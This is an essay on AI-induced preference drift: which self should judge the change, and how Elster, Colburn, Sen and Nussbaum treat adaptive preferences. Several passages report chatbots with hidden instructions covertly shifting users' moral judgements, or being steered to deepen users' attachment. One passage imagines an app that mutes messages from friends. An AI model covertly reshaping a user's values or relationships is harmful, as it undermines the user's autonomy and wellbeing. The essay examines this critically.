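# Which self should judge when AI changes a person's preferences

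## Preference drift and the three possible judges

Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants or values, made up of small steps and never chosen as a whole. People's preferences have always drifted; a new job or circle of friends can leave someone, ten years later, caring about things they once found dull. Conversational AI systems add an influence that is available at any hour and adapts to the person using it, and some people now turn to one many times a day for writing, planning and company. If such a person comes to want different things, whether the change harmed them depends on which values are used to judge it: those they held before, those they hold now, or those they would hold after thinking the matter through under good conditions. These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same life, and philosophers were arguing over them well before chatbots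 existed.

### Preferences and how they change

A preference is a mental state that ranks one option above another and tends to guide choice. Many economists instead use the word as shorthand for the pattern in a person's choices. Under that definition, we can say little about drift except that the pattern differs between month one and month eighteen. If we treat preferences as mental states, we can also ask why the pattern changed, and in particular whether the person changed or only their information did.

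A change in preference is derived when a new fact alters how a person can best get something she already wants. For example, a commuter who always catches the 8:10 train switches to the 8:25 when she hears that the 8:10 now stops at every village. She still wants a quick journey. A fundamental preference doesn't rest on any other preference, and a fundamental change occurs when such a preference shifts, appears or disappears. An amateur boxer who sees a friend badly hurt in the ring may find that the sport no longer attracts him, even though he already knew the risks and the event gave him no new reason to quit. News can also cause a fundamental change if it alters what a person wants at this basic level, rather than how to get it.

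Not everyone accepts that fundamental change happens. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable, and that even addiction and fashion result from changes in what people know and in what they must give up to satisfy their tastes. One can redescribe almost any change this way by assuming enough hidden wants, such as a heroin user's lifelong taste for "euphoria". But these assumptions have little independent support, and drugs are known to act physically on the brain that holds the preference. Still, the redescription is a useful check, because it is easy to mistake a better-informed person for one who has fundamentally changed.

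The distinction matters for judging whether a change harms the person. If the change is derived and the new information is true, her earlier self has little to complain about, since she would have made the same change had someone told her. If the change is fundamental, there may be no fact that would persuade her earlier self, so the judgment depends heavily on whose values count.

Drift has three features. Each step is too small to strike the person as a change in what they care about. They never compare the old wants with the new and choose between them. And although they may well have chosen to use the tool, they did not choose it in order to change their wants. An overnight conversion is not drift, because the step is large. Emigration is not drift either if the person expects the move to change her and goes anyway. Nor is it drift when a man buys a season of opera tickets to acquire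 the taste. The social theorist Jon Elster calls this character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's own wants.

*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) similarly defines drift in AI use as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state the person would not typically have reached alone. The paper adds that such drift implies a substantial loss of agency, which makes the term a negative judgement as well as a description. But people also drift into patience, or into liking their neighbours, and those changes have the same three features.

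### An essayist and her assistant

In an invented case, an essayist starts using an AI assistant for her drafts. At first she values long exploratory essays that start from a question and may end somewhere she had not planned, and she values evenings spent arguing over drafts with friends. Over the next eighteen months, the assistant suggests cuts, most of them good, and replies in seconds, while her friends take a week. She can finish a 900-word piece in an afternoon, and she notices that she likes having finished. She sends her friends fewer drafts, and eventually only links to what she has published. By the end, she prefers short, polished pieces and would rather discuss a draft with the assistant than with anyone else. When a friend asks about the change, she sincerely says she is content.

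Some of the change is surely in her derived preferences, because she has learned that editors take short pieces and that the assistant catches weak paragraphs. A rough test is to imagine her discovering that readers want long essays again and that her friends have their evenings free. If she would go back to her old habits, her fundamental preferences never changed. The case is hard only if she wouldn't care, so we will assume she wouldn't.

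Experiments support parts of her story. The closest evidence on the turn towards the assistant's company comes from Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned topics at random, and the differences between topics are more informative than the averages. Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to talk about anything, but did not rise among those assigned non-personal topics.

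The study had no group that went without AI, and it recorded what people said they would choose rather than whom they turned to. It is also unclear which kind of change the study measured. In the same team's laboratory experiments, five minutes with an empathic chatbot raised people's opinion of how much support an AI can give. That looks like a response to information. Someone who always wanted a good listener and now believes she has found one has undergone a derived change.

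Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants rated the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push the rating up or down. When it argued for strictness, the average rating among 26 people rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Since the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, part of the change could reflect the ordinary tendency of extreme answers to become more moderate when people are asked again, though the team reports analyses that rule this out. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The team infers that the influence went unnoticed,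 but a rating of convincingness is weak evidence for that. The influence was also deliberate, unlike anything in the essayist's case.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely and saw more people in person. They also reported taking some tasks to other people that they would otherwise have given to an AI. These findings concern behaviour and mood, not preferences, but they suggest that the essayist could have started spending fewer evenings with friends before she had any wish to.

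None of these experiments followed people for much more than a month. They therefore do not establish that a year and a half of ordinary use, with an AI that has not been instructed to persuade, shifts fundamental preferences, although such a shift is plausible.

### Why "what the user wants" gives no answer

A helpful AI system is usually expected to do what its user wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a dominant assumption in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Under this assumption, aligning a system with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can. The paper objects that this treats preferences as static and leaves it unclear what alignment means once preferences change.

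Suppose the essayist gives the assistant a 900-word draft with a loose end. The assistant could suggest following the loose end for another 3,000 words or cutting it. Eighteen months ago she would have preferred to follow it, but today she would prefer to cut it. The instruction "do what she wants" therefore doesn't determine which suggestion the assistant should make unless it specifies whether to use her past or current preferences.

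Judging by what she wants today seems right for a single request, since she is the one asking, but over eighteen months the assistant's earlier suggestions help to produce today's ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant that encourages the long essays leaves her wants as they were and satisfies them to degree 6 out of 10, because long essays are hard and friends are busy. An assistant that steers her towards short pieces leaves her with wants that it can satisfy to degree 9. Steering wins by 9 to 6 when scored by what she wants at the end, but the life it produced might get a 2 when scored by what she wanted at the start. Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude more generally, in *Constructive Alignment*, that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot separate systems that respect a person's agency from systems that succeed by shaping what the person comes to want.

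The phrase could also be repaired by saying that the assistant should do what she asked for at the outset, what she "really" wants, or what she would want if she thought about it. Each version replaces the original phrase with a particular self, at a particular time or in a particular condition. AI developers make the same choice, whether they mean to or not. Kanwal and Tran report that, in formal models of changing preferences, each familiar training method favours some moment in a person's history over the others.

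### The three selves and a standard outside them

The earlier self is the essayist with the values she held at the start. If she could see the present, she would probably call it a loss, because she no longer discovers anything by writing her essays and her friends are no longer part of her working life. The case for listening to her is that the assistant had not yet influenced her values, so the drift cannot have biased her judgment. But she has never lived the life she condemns, and her own values also had outside sources, perhaps a teacher or a magazine she admired at twenty. Giving her the last word also risks lock-in, which means fixing a person's values at one moment and disregarding later changes, including good ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises this worry for whole societies, since assistants that hold users to their historical preferences could anchor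 them to values that are going out of date.

The later self, the essayist as she is now, sees the change as progress. She finds the old essays slack and a little vain, and she does not miss the arguments. It is her life, which is a strong reason to take her word. But her approval came out of the same eighteen months as the preferences it approves of. Her wish for the assistant's company also doesn't show that the company is good for her. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomized trials with 3,534 people in which, over four weeks, chatbots that researchers had steered to seek a relationship became less enjoyable while people's intention to seek AI companionship grew. Her assistant may be nothing like those chatbots, but the trials show that people can want more of something while enjoying it less.

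The idealized self is the essayist as she would be if she were informed, clear-headed and had time to reflect. She judges by reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's own preference after considering it and, on some accounts, after considering how one came to have it. Her verdict is harder to predict and may well be split. She might keep the short form because she realizes that half her digressions were ways of avoiding the point, but want her friends back because she realizes that she never decided to give them up. She might also appeal to a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change, such as a wish to go on developing as a writer but not by default. This judge is appealing because she can side with the earlier self on one matter and the later self on another. However, nobody can interview her, and her reflection has to start from some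 set of values. Starting from her values of eighteen months ago may lead to a different verdict than starting from today's.

A fourth possibility is to use a standard that does not depend on what any of these selves wants. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum assess lives partly by capabilities, the things a person is really able to do or be, whether or not they want them. By this standard, one would ask whether the essayist could still sustain a long argument if she tried, and whether her friends would still read a draft if she sent one. If not, she has lost something, even if she does not miss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose a standard for the AI system, which should meet norms appropriate to its social role that the people with a stake in that role negotiate and agree on. For a writing assistant, those norms might resemble what writers expect of a good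 editor, who helps them write their own piece and not the editor's. The two standards can give different results, since the assistant might have met its norms while the essayist's abilities declined from disuse.

Both face the complaint that they let outsiders overrule a competent adult who says she is content. The role-based standard is independent of the essayist's drift, but it still depends on what the stakeholders who negotiate it want. If most of them have spent the same eighteen months with similar assistants, the norms they agree on may have drifted as well.

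## Elster on preferences that adapt to what is available

The essayist says she is content, and contentment usually counts as evidence that a life is going well. Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences gives a reason to discount that evidence in some cases. An adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. The standard example is the fable behind Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). A starving fox sees ripe grapes hanging too high for him, declares them too green to eat, and talks himself out of wanting them.

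### The fox and his grapes

In La Fontaine's version, the fox seems to hold a false belief about the grapes, which he could correct by tasting one. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes a harder case, in which the fox has no false belief about the grapes but stops wanting them, or even comes to want not to eat them. The fox then has what he wants, so if something is wrong with his preference, the problem must be how he acquired it.

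Elster's explanation is causal. The fox wants grapes he can't have, and wanting them makes him uncomfortable. A drive to relieve that discomfort weakens his desire until he wants only what he can get. He neither decides on this nor notices it, because the process works "behind his back". If someone asked him why he had lost interest, he would say the grapes were sour.

Adaptive preferences reverse the order of explanation in the ordinary theory of choice, where circumstances limit what a person can do and her preferences then select from what remains. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, notes that social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking, also assumes that the available options do not affect those preferences. If the options do affect preferences, nobody can defend a distribution just by pointing out that people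 are happy with their share, because their preferences may have adapted to it.

In the book's title chapter, Elster uses this to argue against utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. They seem committed to the view that the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour anyway. Holton finds two objections in Elster's argument. The first is that if wants adapt without limit, every arrangement satisfies them, so the rule "satisfy people's wants" no longer favours one arrangement over another. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

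The claim that he would have done better rests on intuition, but treating his preference as evidence supports a more modest conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fox who can't reach some grapes calls them sour nine times in ten, whether they are sweet or sour. If we thought there was a 50% chance that they were sour before he spoke, we should still think so afterwards. But if a fox who has tasted the grapes calls sour ones sour nine times in ten and sweet ones sour only once in ten, the same remark from him should raise that probability to 90%. Similarly, if a person would have ended up content without some option whether or not it was good for her, her contentment isn't evidence of whether it was good for her, or that she has lost anything.

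Adaptation also tends to overshoot, changing a preference more than the circumstances require. Suppose a violinist who fails to get into an orchestra and can only teach had valued the orchestra at 10 and teaching at 6. To be at peace with her position, she only needs to lower her value for the orchestra to 6 or raise her value for teaching to 10. If she lowers the orchestra to 2 instead, she will turn down a seat when one opens, and so miss out because of the overshoot even though the original obstacle is gone.

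### Character planning

A Stoic or a Buddhist may also end up wanting only what he can have. Elster calls this character planning if it is done on purpose, and he thinks it is good for a person's autonomy, or at least free of the fox's fault. In one of the chapter's epigraphs, Serge-Christophe Kolm writes that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it came from seeing through desire rather than from having an illusion about the grapes.

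The fox and the Buddhist can have exactly the same wants, so Elster has to distinguish them by the processes that formed those wants. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts of the difference between these processes in Elster's text and argues that none of them works.

Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with planning, in which a person deliberately shapes his own wants. Colburn replies that planning also has causes, unless the planner's deliberations escape physical determinism, and Elster gives no argument that they do.

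The planner is conscious of what he is doing and the fox isn't, but that doesn't seem to be why the fox's preference lacks autonomy. Most preferences form without anyone's attention. People don't usually decide to become hungry, and they rarely have to make themselves want sleep at the end of the day. If forming a preference unconsciously made it non-autonomous, eating and sleeping would nearly always be failures of autonomy.

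Elster also writes that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas meta-preferences shape the planner's. The Buddhist wants to be free of craving, and he changes his cravings to fit that wish. Colburn spends longest on this proposal because it fits a well-known family of theories that define autonomy as approving of one's own desires. He gives counterexamples in both directions. A meta-preference can itself be an adaptation, as when a wife with few other opportunities comes to want to have only obedient desires (Colburn adapts the case from Marilyn Friedman). An ordinary drive can also motivate deliberate planning. Someone who is always hungry, for instance, might cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more of it.

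Colburn traces these failures to Elster's lack of a definition of autonomy. Elster says that autonomy is for desires what judgment is for belief. He also describes autonomous preferences as those that no irrelevant causal process has shaped, but admits that this is "a singularly unhelpful explanation". So he instead lists the processes that undermine autonomy and treats autonomy as whatever is left. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we can't explain why sour grapes belongs on the list unless we already know what autonomy is.

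The philosopher David Zimmerman worries that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with dramatically few options deliberately roots out the desires that make her unhappy. Although she does this knowingly, her case seems closer to the fox's than to the monk's. Elster himself came to think he had been too enthusiastic about the power to choose one's character. Some states arise only as by-products of doing something else. For example, an insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and Stendhal could not become natural by trying.

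### Two repairs

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes character planning from sour grapes by the preferences a person ends up with, which are coherent only after character planning. As Colburn reports the idea, the fox changes his ranking of particular things without any reasoning about kinds of things, while a planner can also adjust the reasons behind the ranking. Suppose a man fails to get a job on a newspaper and now says he prefers his post in insurance. If he still believes that interesting work matters more than short hours, and still thinks the newspaper job offered interesting work, his preference no longer fits his view of jobs in general. A planner would change that general view, perhaps by learning to care more about his evenings, and the preference for insurance would follow from it.

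We can check for this by asking the man what he values in a job. However, an adaptation that spreads far enough becomes coherent. Zimmerman imagines a fox who forms the convenient belief that all vermilion grapes are sour, so that his particular and general views agree perfectly. Colburn sides with Zimmerman and sets Bovens's proposal aside, arguing that it is based on the content of the preferences and so misses important kinds of adaptation.

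Colburn's own solution starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her pursuits valuable if she reflects on them, even if she never does. Her reflection must also be independent, and covert influence destroys independence. An influence is covert if it can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it. An influence she merely hasn't noticed isn't covert if it would still explain her preference once she knew about it.

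Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and suppose they want it because it is nice. If they learn about the adverts, they may find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the craving. In either case, the advert alone no longer explains a want that they sincerely hold. By contrast, a man who learns that low blood sugar is making him hungry stays hungry for that reason, so the influence was unnoticed but not covert. The fox fails the test because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only ground for the belief is that he can't reach them. The Buddhist passes because he knows why he stopped wanting things.

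Colburn's definition draws the line in a more plausible place than any of Elster's three versions, but it has an odd result for the fox who has no false belief. He might say, "I stopped wanting them because I couldn't have them, and I don't miss them", as people say about careers they gave up. His preference survives his knowing the explanation, so on Colburn's definition nothing covert happened. Yet knowing the explanation doesn't make his contentment better evidence about the grapes, since he would have reached it however sweet they were. An adapted preference can therefore be poor evidence even when the person's autonomy is undamaged, and Colburn's repair deals only with autonomy.

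### Doubts about the whole idea

La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. The philosopher Donald Bruckner in effect answered yes in 2009, at least for many of the people whom other philosophers compare to the fox. His defence comes to this:

1. A person's preferences ordinarily give her some reason to act on them, though other considerations can outweigh or cancel it.
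2. Preferences in general are sensitive to a person's past choices and circumstances, and we don't distrust them all for that.
3. We should therefore presume that an adaptive preference is rational too, unless something specific counts against it.
4. What counts against it is the person's own appraisal. If she would disown the preference on reflection, the presumption fails, and if she would endorse it, she has good reason to pursue it.

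Someone could object to the first step, since a sudden urge to drink cyanide arguably gives no reason to drink it, but that exception seems too odd to threaten the argument. The second step is weaker. A fondness for childhood dishes depends on the past, but that past includes eating them, so the fondness is some evidence of how they taste, whereas a preference that depends on an option being unavailable is no evidence about what the person gave up. Bruckner could answer that people can have good reason to pursue what is available without evidence about what isn't. That is surely right when the option is gone for good, because a violinist who can only teach had better learn to like teaching. It is less convincing when someone else could reopen the option and is deciding whether to do so.

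The argument depends mostly on the step about appraisal, which Bruckner admits needs more work. After brief reflection, people might endorse irrational preferences, such as circular ones, but nobody could meet a standard that required full information about every alternative. A separate objection, which doesn't depend on reflection, is that someone who sets her aspirations very low to avoid frustration might endorse them sincerely and still be wasting her talents. Bruckner resists this objection, but a reader who finds it persuasive will want a standard independent of the person's own approval.

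Dale Dorsey made a more radical criticism in 2017. He takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive, so the attention to adaptation is a red herring.

There is a case that adaptation itself doesn't make a preference defective. If it did, every preference formed by adaptation would be defective. But a runner whose knee gives out may come to love swimming without noticing the change, and hardly anyone would call her love of swimming defective. Now imagine two men who despise education. One has adapted to a town without a school, while the other lives next door to a good one and picked up the attitude from his father. If something is wrong with despising education, it seems to be wrong in both cases. Something other than adaptation explains what is wrong, perhaps a false belief or the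 poverty of the life that results.

Critics of Elster had already argued for part of this conclusion. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues that people can adjust their desires to what they can achieve and still be autonomous and rational. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey by accepting that only some adaptive preferences are problematic and arguing that, in those cases, people mistakenly change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. For example, a writer who once used "a good essay" to mean one that finds something out might now use it to mean one that reads cleanly. She can sincerely say that she has always cared about writing good essays, and she doesn't notice the change because she still uses the same word. This is a real error, but people could make it without losing any options, so Dorsey might accept the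 diagnosis and keep his conclusion.

Colburn's account is open to the same response. If sour grapes are bad because they involve covert influence, then subliminal advertising is bad for the same reason, and adaptation is only one form of covert influence. Only Elster's point about evidence still stands. Knowing that a preference is adaptive doesn't show that the preference is bad, but it does remove one of the usual reasons for thinking that the person is well off without the thing she gave up. That matters to someone deciding whether to give it to her.

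### Whether AI-induced drift is adaptation

In his 1986 essay, Elster lists several processes that shape a person's preferences from outside. She may adapt to what is possible, to what other people do, or to what she has done in the past, or she may be driven to differ from these as much as she can. Only adapting to what is possible is sour grapes. An AI system could therefore change what someone wants, and Elster would consider it a loss of autonomy, without producing an adaptive preference. The change is adaptive only if something narrowed her options and her wants changed because of that.

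An assistant can do this by taking over a skill. A man who lets it write all his difficult letters for two years may find that he can no longer write one, and then decide that letter-writing was always a chore. An assistant can also narrow what seems possible to someone. Suppose a father asks it each week where to take his children on Saturday, and it only ever proposes places within twenty minutes' drive. After a year he thinks of the coast as too far away, and probably not much fun, although it is no harder to reach than before. The case is less clear if he has simply forgotten about the coast. Colburn describes adaptation as resting on a belief that some option is unavailable, and a father who has forgotten the coast has no such belief. It seems reasonable to count him anyway, since his wants have still adjusted to the narrower range of options he sees. His case may be easier to remedy,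 however, because a reminder might be enough.

In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot with hidden instructions shifted people's moral ratings through persuasion, without taking away any option they had before, so the shift wasn't adaptive. The change may still have been covert in Colburn's sense. Telling people about the instructions would test this by showing whether they kept the new ratings for the same reasons. A change through conversation needn't be a defect, though. Elster has considerable sympathy for the idea that public argument can improve what people want by exposing them to reasons they would otherwise avoid. He also gives a warning that applies to chatbots as much as to parliaments: people who change their opinions to match what they have been saying, merely to relieve the discomfort of a mismatch, don't gain autonomous preferences that way.

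Habit and craving are also separate from adaptation. Shi and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to choose an AI for discussing personal issues. The assigned conversations didn't take away anyone's friends, so a good experience with the chatbot, or habit, explains the result better than sour grapes does. People who used the chatbots steered to seek a relationship came to want AI companionship more but enjoyed the conversations less. This looks more like addiction, which Elster treats as distinct from adaptation. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of others in person, which suggests that human company often remains available.

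Elster treats wants that someone else deliberately induces as a separate matter from sour grapes. The fox changes his mind about the grapes without anyone influencing him, and the 1986 list contains only processes that can run without anyone intending the result. The essay mentions the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that politicians manipulate voters' preferences only to set it aside, because it blurs the line between counting preferences and changing them through rational discussion. Elster's general complaint, that the source of the change lies outside the person, still clearly applies to manipulation, so a manipulated want would lack autonomy even though it isn't adaptive.

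Manipulation and sour grapes can combine. Suppose a company wants users to prefer its companion chatbot to their friends, so it designs the app to mute messages from other people during the evening. The company is manipulating its users, and a user who gradually concludes that his friends were never very interesting is showing ordinary sour grapes. Covert influence can also serve character planning. Colburn notes that someone who fails at open character planning might ask an expert in covert influence to change him. If a user tells an assistant, "make me more patient, and don't tell me how", this still counts as character planning because he decided to change, even though the means are covert.

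### What this means for the essayist

The essayist's preferences changed in several ways, and not all for the same reason. She began to prefer short pieces when she noticed that she liked having finished. She could still write a long essay then, and the assistant had added an option without removing one, so this change looks like a mixture of learning and habit. Her fading wish to argue with friends is more likely to be adaptation. Her friends had always taken a week to respond, so their slowness alone can't explain the change. But once she sent fewer drafts, they may have stopped expecting them and filled their evenings with other things. Her preference for the assistant's company is partly sour grapes if she lost interest because her friends had become less available, but not if she lost interest first.

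The order of events is therefore better evidence than her present attitude. We assumed earlier that she wouldn't return to her old habits even if her friends were free and readers wanted long essays. That doesn't rule out the influence of lost options, because an adaptation that has overshot would produce the same refusal, as it did for the violinist who turned down the orchestra.

Bovens's idea suggests also asking her what she admires in other people's essays. If she still loves ones that digress and lead to a discovery, her contempt for her own old work doesn't fit her general standards, and we should suspect that something other than judgment produced it. Colburn's test calls for telling her that the assistant nearly always suggested cuts and almost never suggested following a loose end. If she replies that she knows, and that she likes short pieces partly because she got used to them,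 the influence wasn't covert. It was covert if she had believed that her digressions were simply bad, and now sees that she believed it only because nobody had encouraged them for eighteen months.

Even if part of her contentment is adaptive, it doesn't follow that anyone may overrule her. Elster aimed his argument at people who use preferences to justify a collective decision, and he accepts that consumers should have the final say where a choice affects only themselves. The essayist may therefore write what she likes. But her assistant selects which suggestions she sees, which puts it in something like the position of the person deciding whether to offer the fox any grapes. If it suggests only cuts, and its developer defends this by saying that she prefers short pieces, the defence is circular in the same way as the utilitarian argument Elster criticised. The assistant could easily show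 her the longer version now and then and leave the choice with her.

Discounting the later self's contentment doesn't make the earlier self the right judge, because her preferences may have been adaptive too. Before she had the assistant, the essayist couldn't finish a polished piece in an afternoon, and she could get criticism only by spending slow evenings with friends. Perhaps she thought short pieces were shallow because she had never managed to write a good one.

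## Sen and Nussbaum on preferences shaped by deprivation

If the essayist's old preferences may have adapted to her circumstances as much as her new ones, we could ask what she is able to do instead of what she prefers. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed this approach for people far worse off than she is, mostly poor women in India. Many of these women seemed to expect so little that measuring their satisfaction made their lives look better than they were.

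### Contentment where people expect little

People who have lived with deprivation for a long time may be used to it, unaware that things could change, or resigned. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, points out that it then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and to want only what they can get, because this spares them constant disappointment. A measure of welfare based on happiness or satisfied desire will show little wrong with such a life, even if the person is underfed and overworked. Sen blames the measure, so unlike Elster, he doesn't need to find a fault in how the person's wants formed.

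Some scholars doubted that personal welfare is a usable idea in these settings, since a rural Indian woman may answer a question about her own welfare by describing her family's. Sen replies that this outlook varies between women and can change sharply, such as when they take paid work outside the home. He adds that illness and undernourishment harm a woman whether or not she thinks in terms of her own interests. He therefore proposes judging well-being by capabilities, such as being able to eat enough, avoid preventable illness, read, and take part in the life of the community.

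Low expectations can also make deprivation worse. Sen describes a household as a bargain in which members gain by cooperating but compete over how to divide the gains. In the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured against having no agreement. Suppose a couple has 10 units of food to divide, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. If each cares only about their own share, they take 5 units each. But if the wife values each unit her husband eats as much as a quarter of a unit for herself, the product is largest when she gets about 3.3 units and he gets 6.7. The numbers are invented, and Sen doesn't commit himself to Nash's rule. He claims only that someone who gives less weight to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal. A worse deal now, such as less schooling, weakens her bargaining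 position later.

### The widows of Singur

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) reported the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen's 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities* drew attention to the answers of widowed people. Among widowers, 48.5% described their health as ill or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows. Nearly all of the gap comes from the "indifferent" category, which included 45.6% of widowers and no widows. The shares who called themselves ill were almost equal, at 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows.

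Sen takes the widows' answers as a sign that they had learned not to regard poor health as something to complain about. It is hard to believe that they were much healthier than the widowers, as the answers suggest, because other studies he cites from India and Bangladesh found that women and girls tended to get less food and medical care than men and boys.

The percentages alone can't establish this. They don't measure how ill either group was, so we can't calculate how much illness the widows left out. A widow might have known she was unwell but seen no point in telling an official, which would not be adaptation. The widows may also have been younger than the widowers, if young widowers found it easier to remarry. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that when two groups differ this much in what they are willing to call poor health, their answers are a bad basis for deciding which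 group needs a doctor.

Sen later made a similar comparison between whole populations. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) recounts his argument that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and longest lives, report the most illness, while people in states with very poor schools and clinics, such as Bihar, report the least. People in the United States report even higher rates of the same diseases than people in Kerala. Sen attributes this pattern to education and medical care, which help people recognize when they are ill.

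Comparisons between individuals fit Sen's account less well. Srinivasan and colleagues summarize an analysis of national surveys from the 1990s and 2004, which found that Indians with no formal education had about one and a half times the odds of reporting illness as those with more schooling. In their own analysis of a 2014 survey, people of lower social and economic status also reported more illness. If deprivation mainly taught people to overlook illness, we might expect the opposite.

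But both effects could be present. Suppose 60% of poor people are ill and half of them report it, while 20% of rich people are ill and all of them report it. The poor then report more illness, 30% against 20%, even though half of their illness is missing from the figures. Only medical examinations of the same people could show whether this is happening, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that researchers have yet to establish a reliable link between survey answers and clinical findings. The results would affect estimates of how often people are content but badly off, but Sen's general point that this can happen doesn't depend on them.

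### Vasanti and the list of central capabilities

Nussbaum's chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot and not a violation of her rights. She eventually left him, came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity, and began helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

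Nussbaum uses such cases to argue against the view that social policy should add up people's existing preferences and treat them all alike. If Vasanti's earlier acceptance counted in favour of her marriage, the theory would give no basis for criticizing the arrangements that taught her to accept it.

Defenders of preferences can reply that only informed desires should count. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, would correct mistakes of fact and reasoning and disregard sadistic or malicious desires. Nussbaum objects that malicious desires are still desires, so excluding them depends on a moral judgment from outside the theory. More information also may not be enough in Vasanti's case. She knew that the beatings hurt but lacked the idea that they wronged her, and it is unclear whether a theory of informed desire can count that idea as information without relying on a moral standard.

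Nussbaum therefore begins with a list of ten central capabilities. They include a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of imagination and thought, affiliation with others, play, and practical reason, the ability to form a view of the good and reflect critically on how to live. In her view, a decent society must bring everyone up to a threshold on each. Nussbaum accepts in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that this goes against what many women have wanted for themselves, as well as what men have wanted for them. By this standard, Vasanti's marriage harmed her, whether we ask her when she accepted it or after she left.

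The list overrides people's wants only in a limited way, because the goal is capability (what people are able to do or be), not functioning (what they actually do or are). Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but could choose to eat, so only the starvation is unacceptable under the list. Similarly, a society owes Vasanti a real chance to live safely apart from her husband, but it needn't make her leave.

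### Whether the women wanted something better all along

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that the women in Nussbaum's examples probably never had adapted preferences. On Baber's account, a person prefers one thing to another if she is disposed to choose it given all the relevant information. Because this disposition isn't a feeling, she can prefer something that she never longs for and may never have heard of. In Baber's reconstruction, Vasanti ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and destitution without beatings last. She chose the second because she believed that the first was unavailable. When her family unexpectedly took her back, she got what she had preferred all along.

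Baber treats Jayamma in the same way. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for less than men earned and didn't complain, because she saw that nobody like her got a better job. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met malnourished women who had apparently felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to protest. It is hard to imagine that they had liked dirty water before. They learned that improvement was possible, which made protest worthwhile. Baber concludes that poor women need money, decent roads and reliable electricity, and that programmes to correct their outlook are patronizing.

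Baber contrasts the women in India with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. The hostages became attached to their captors, refused help from officials and defended the robbers after their release. One of them later said that in such a situation your values change. The women took better options when these became available, but the hostages didn't, and Baber counts only the hostages as people whose preferences had changed.

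This account is probably right about Jayamma, and it should make us slower to infer a person's values from her silence. It is less convincing about Vasanti. Baber writes that Nussbaum reports no change of heart in these women, but Nussbaum does say that Vasanti once thought differently about her bodily integrity. Baber could answer that Vasanti had only been ignorant of other moral codes, and some evidence suggests that such ignorance matters. The share of women in Nigeria who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in a study of several African countries, women with secondary education were less likely to accept it. But if learning a new moral code counts as gaining information, almost any change of values could count as the discovery of an old preference, and it becomes hard to test the claim that the women's preferences never changed.

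Baber's definition also departs from what people now want. An economist who asked Jayamma whether she was content would learn little about what she would choose with full information. Baber and Nussbaum therefore agree that her contentment is a poor guide, but Baber would replace it with her hidden preferences and Nussbaum with a list of capabilities.

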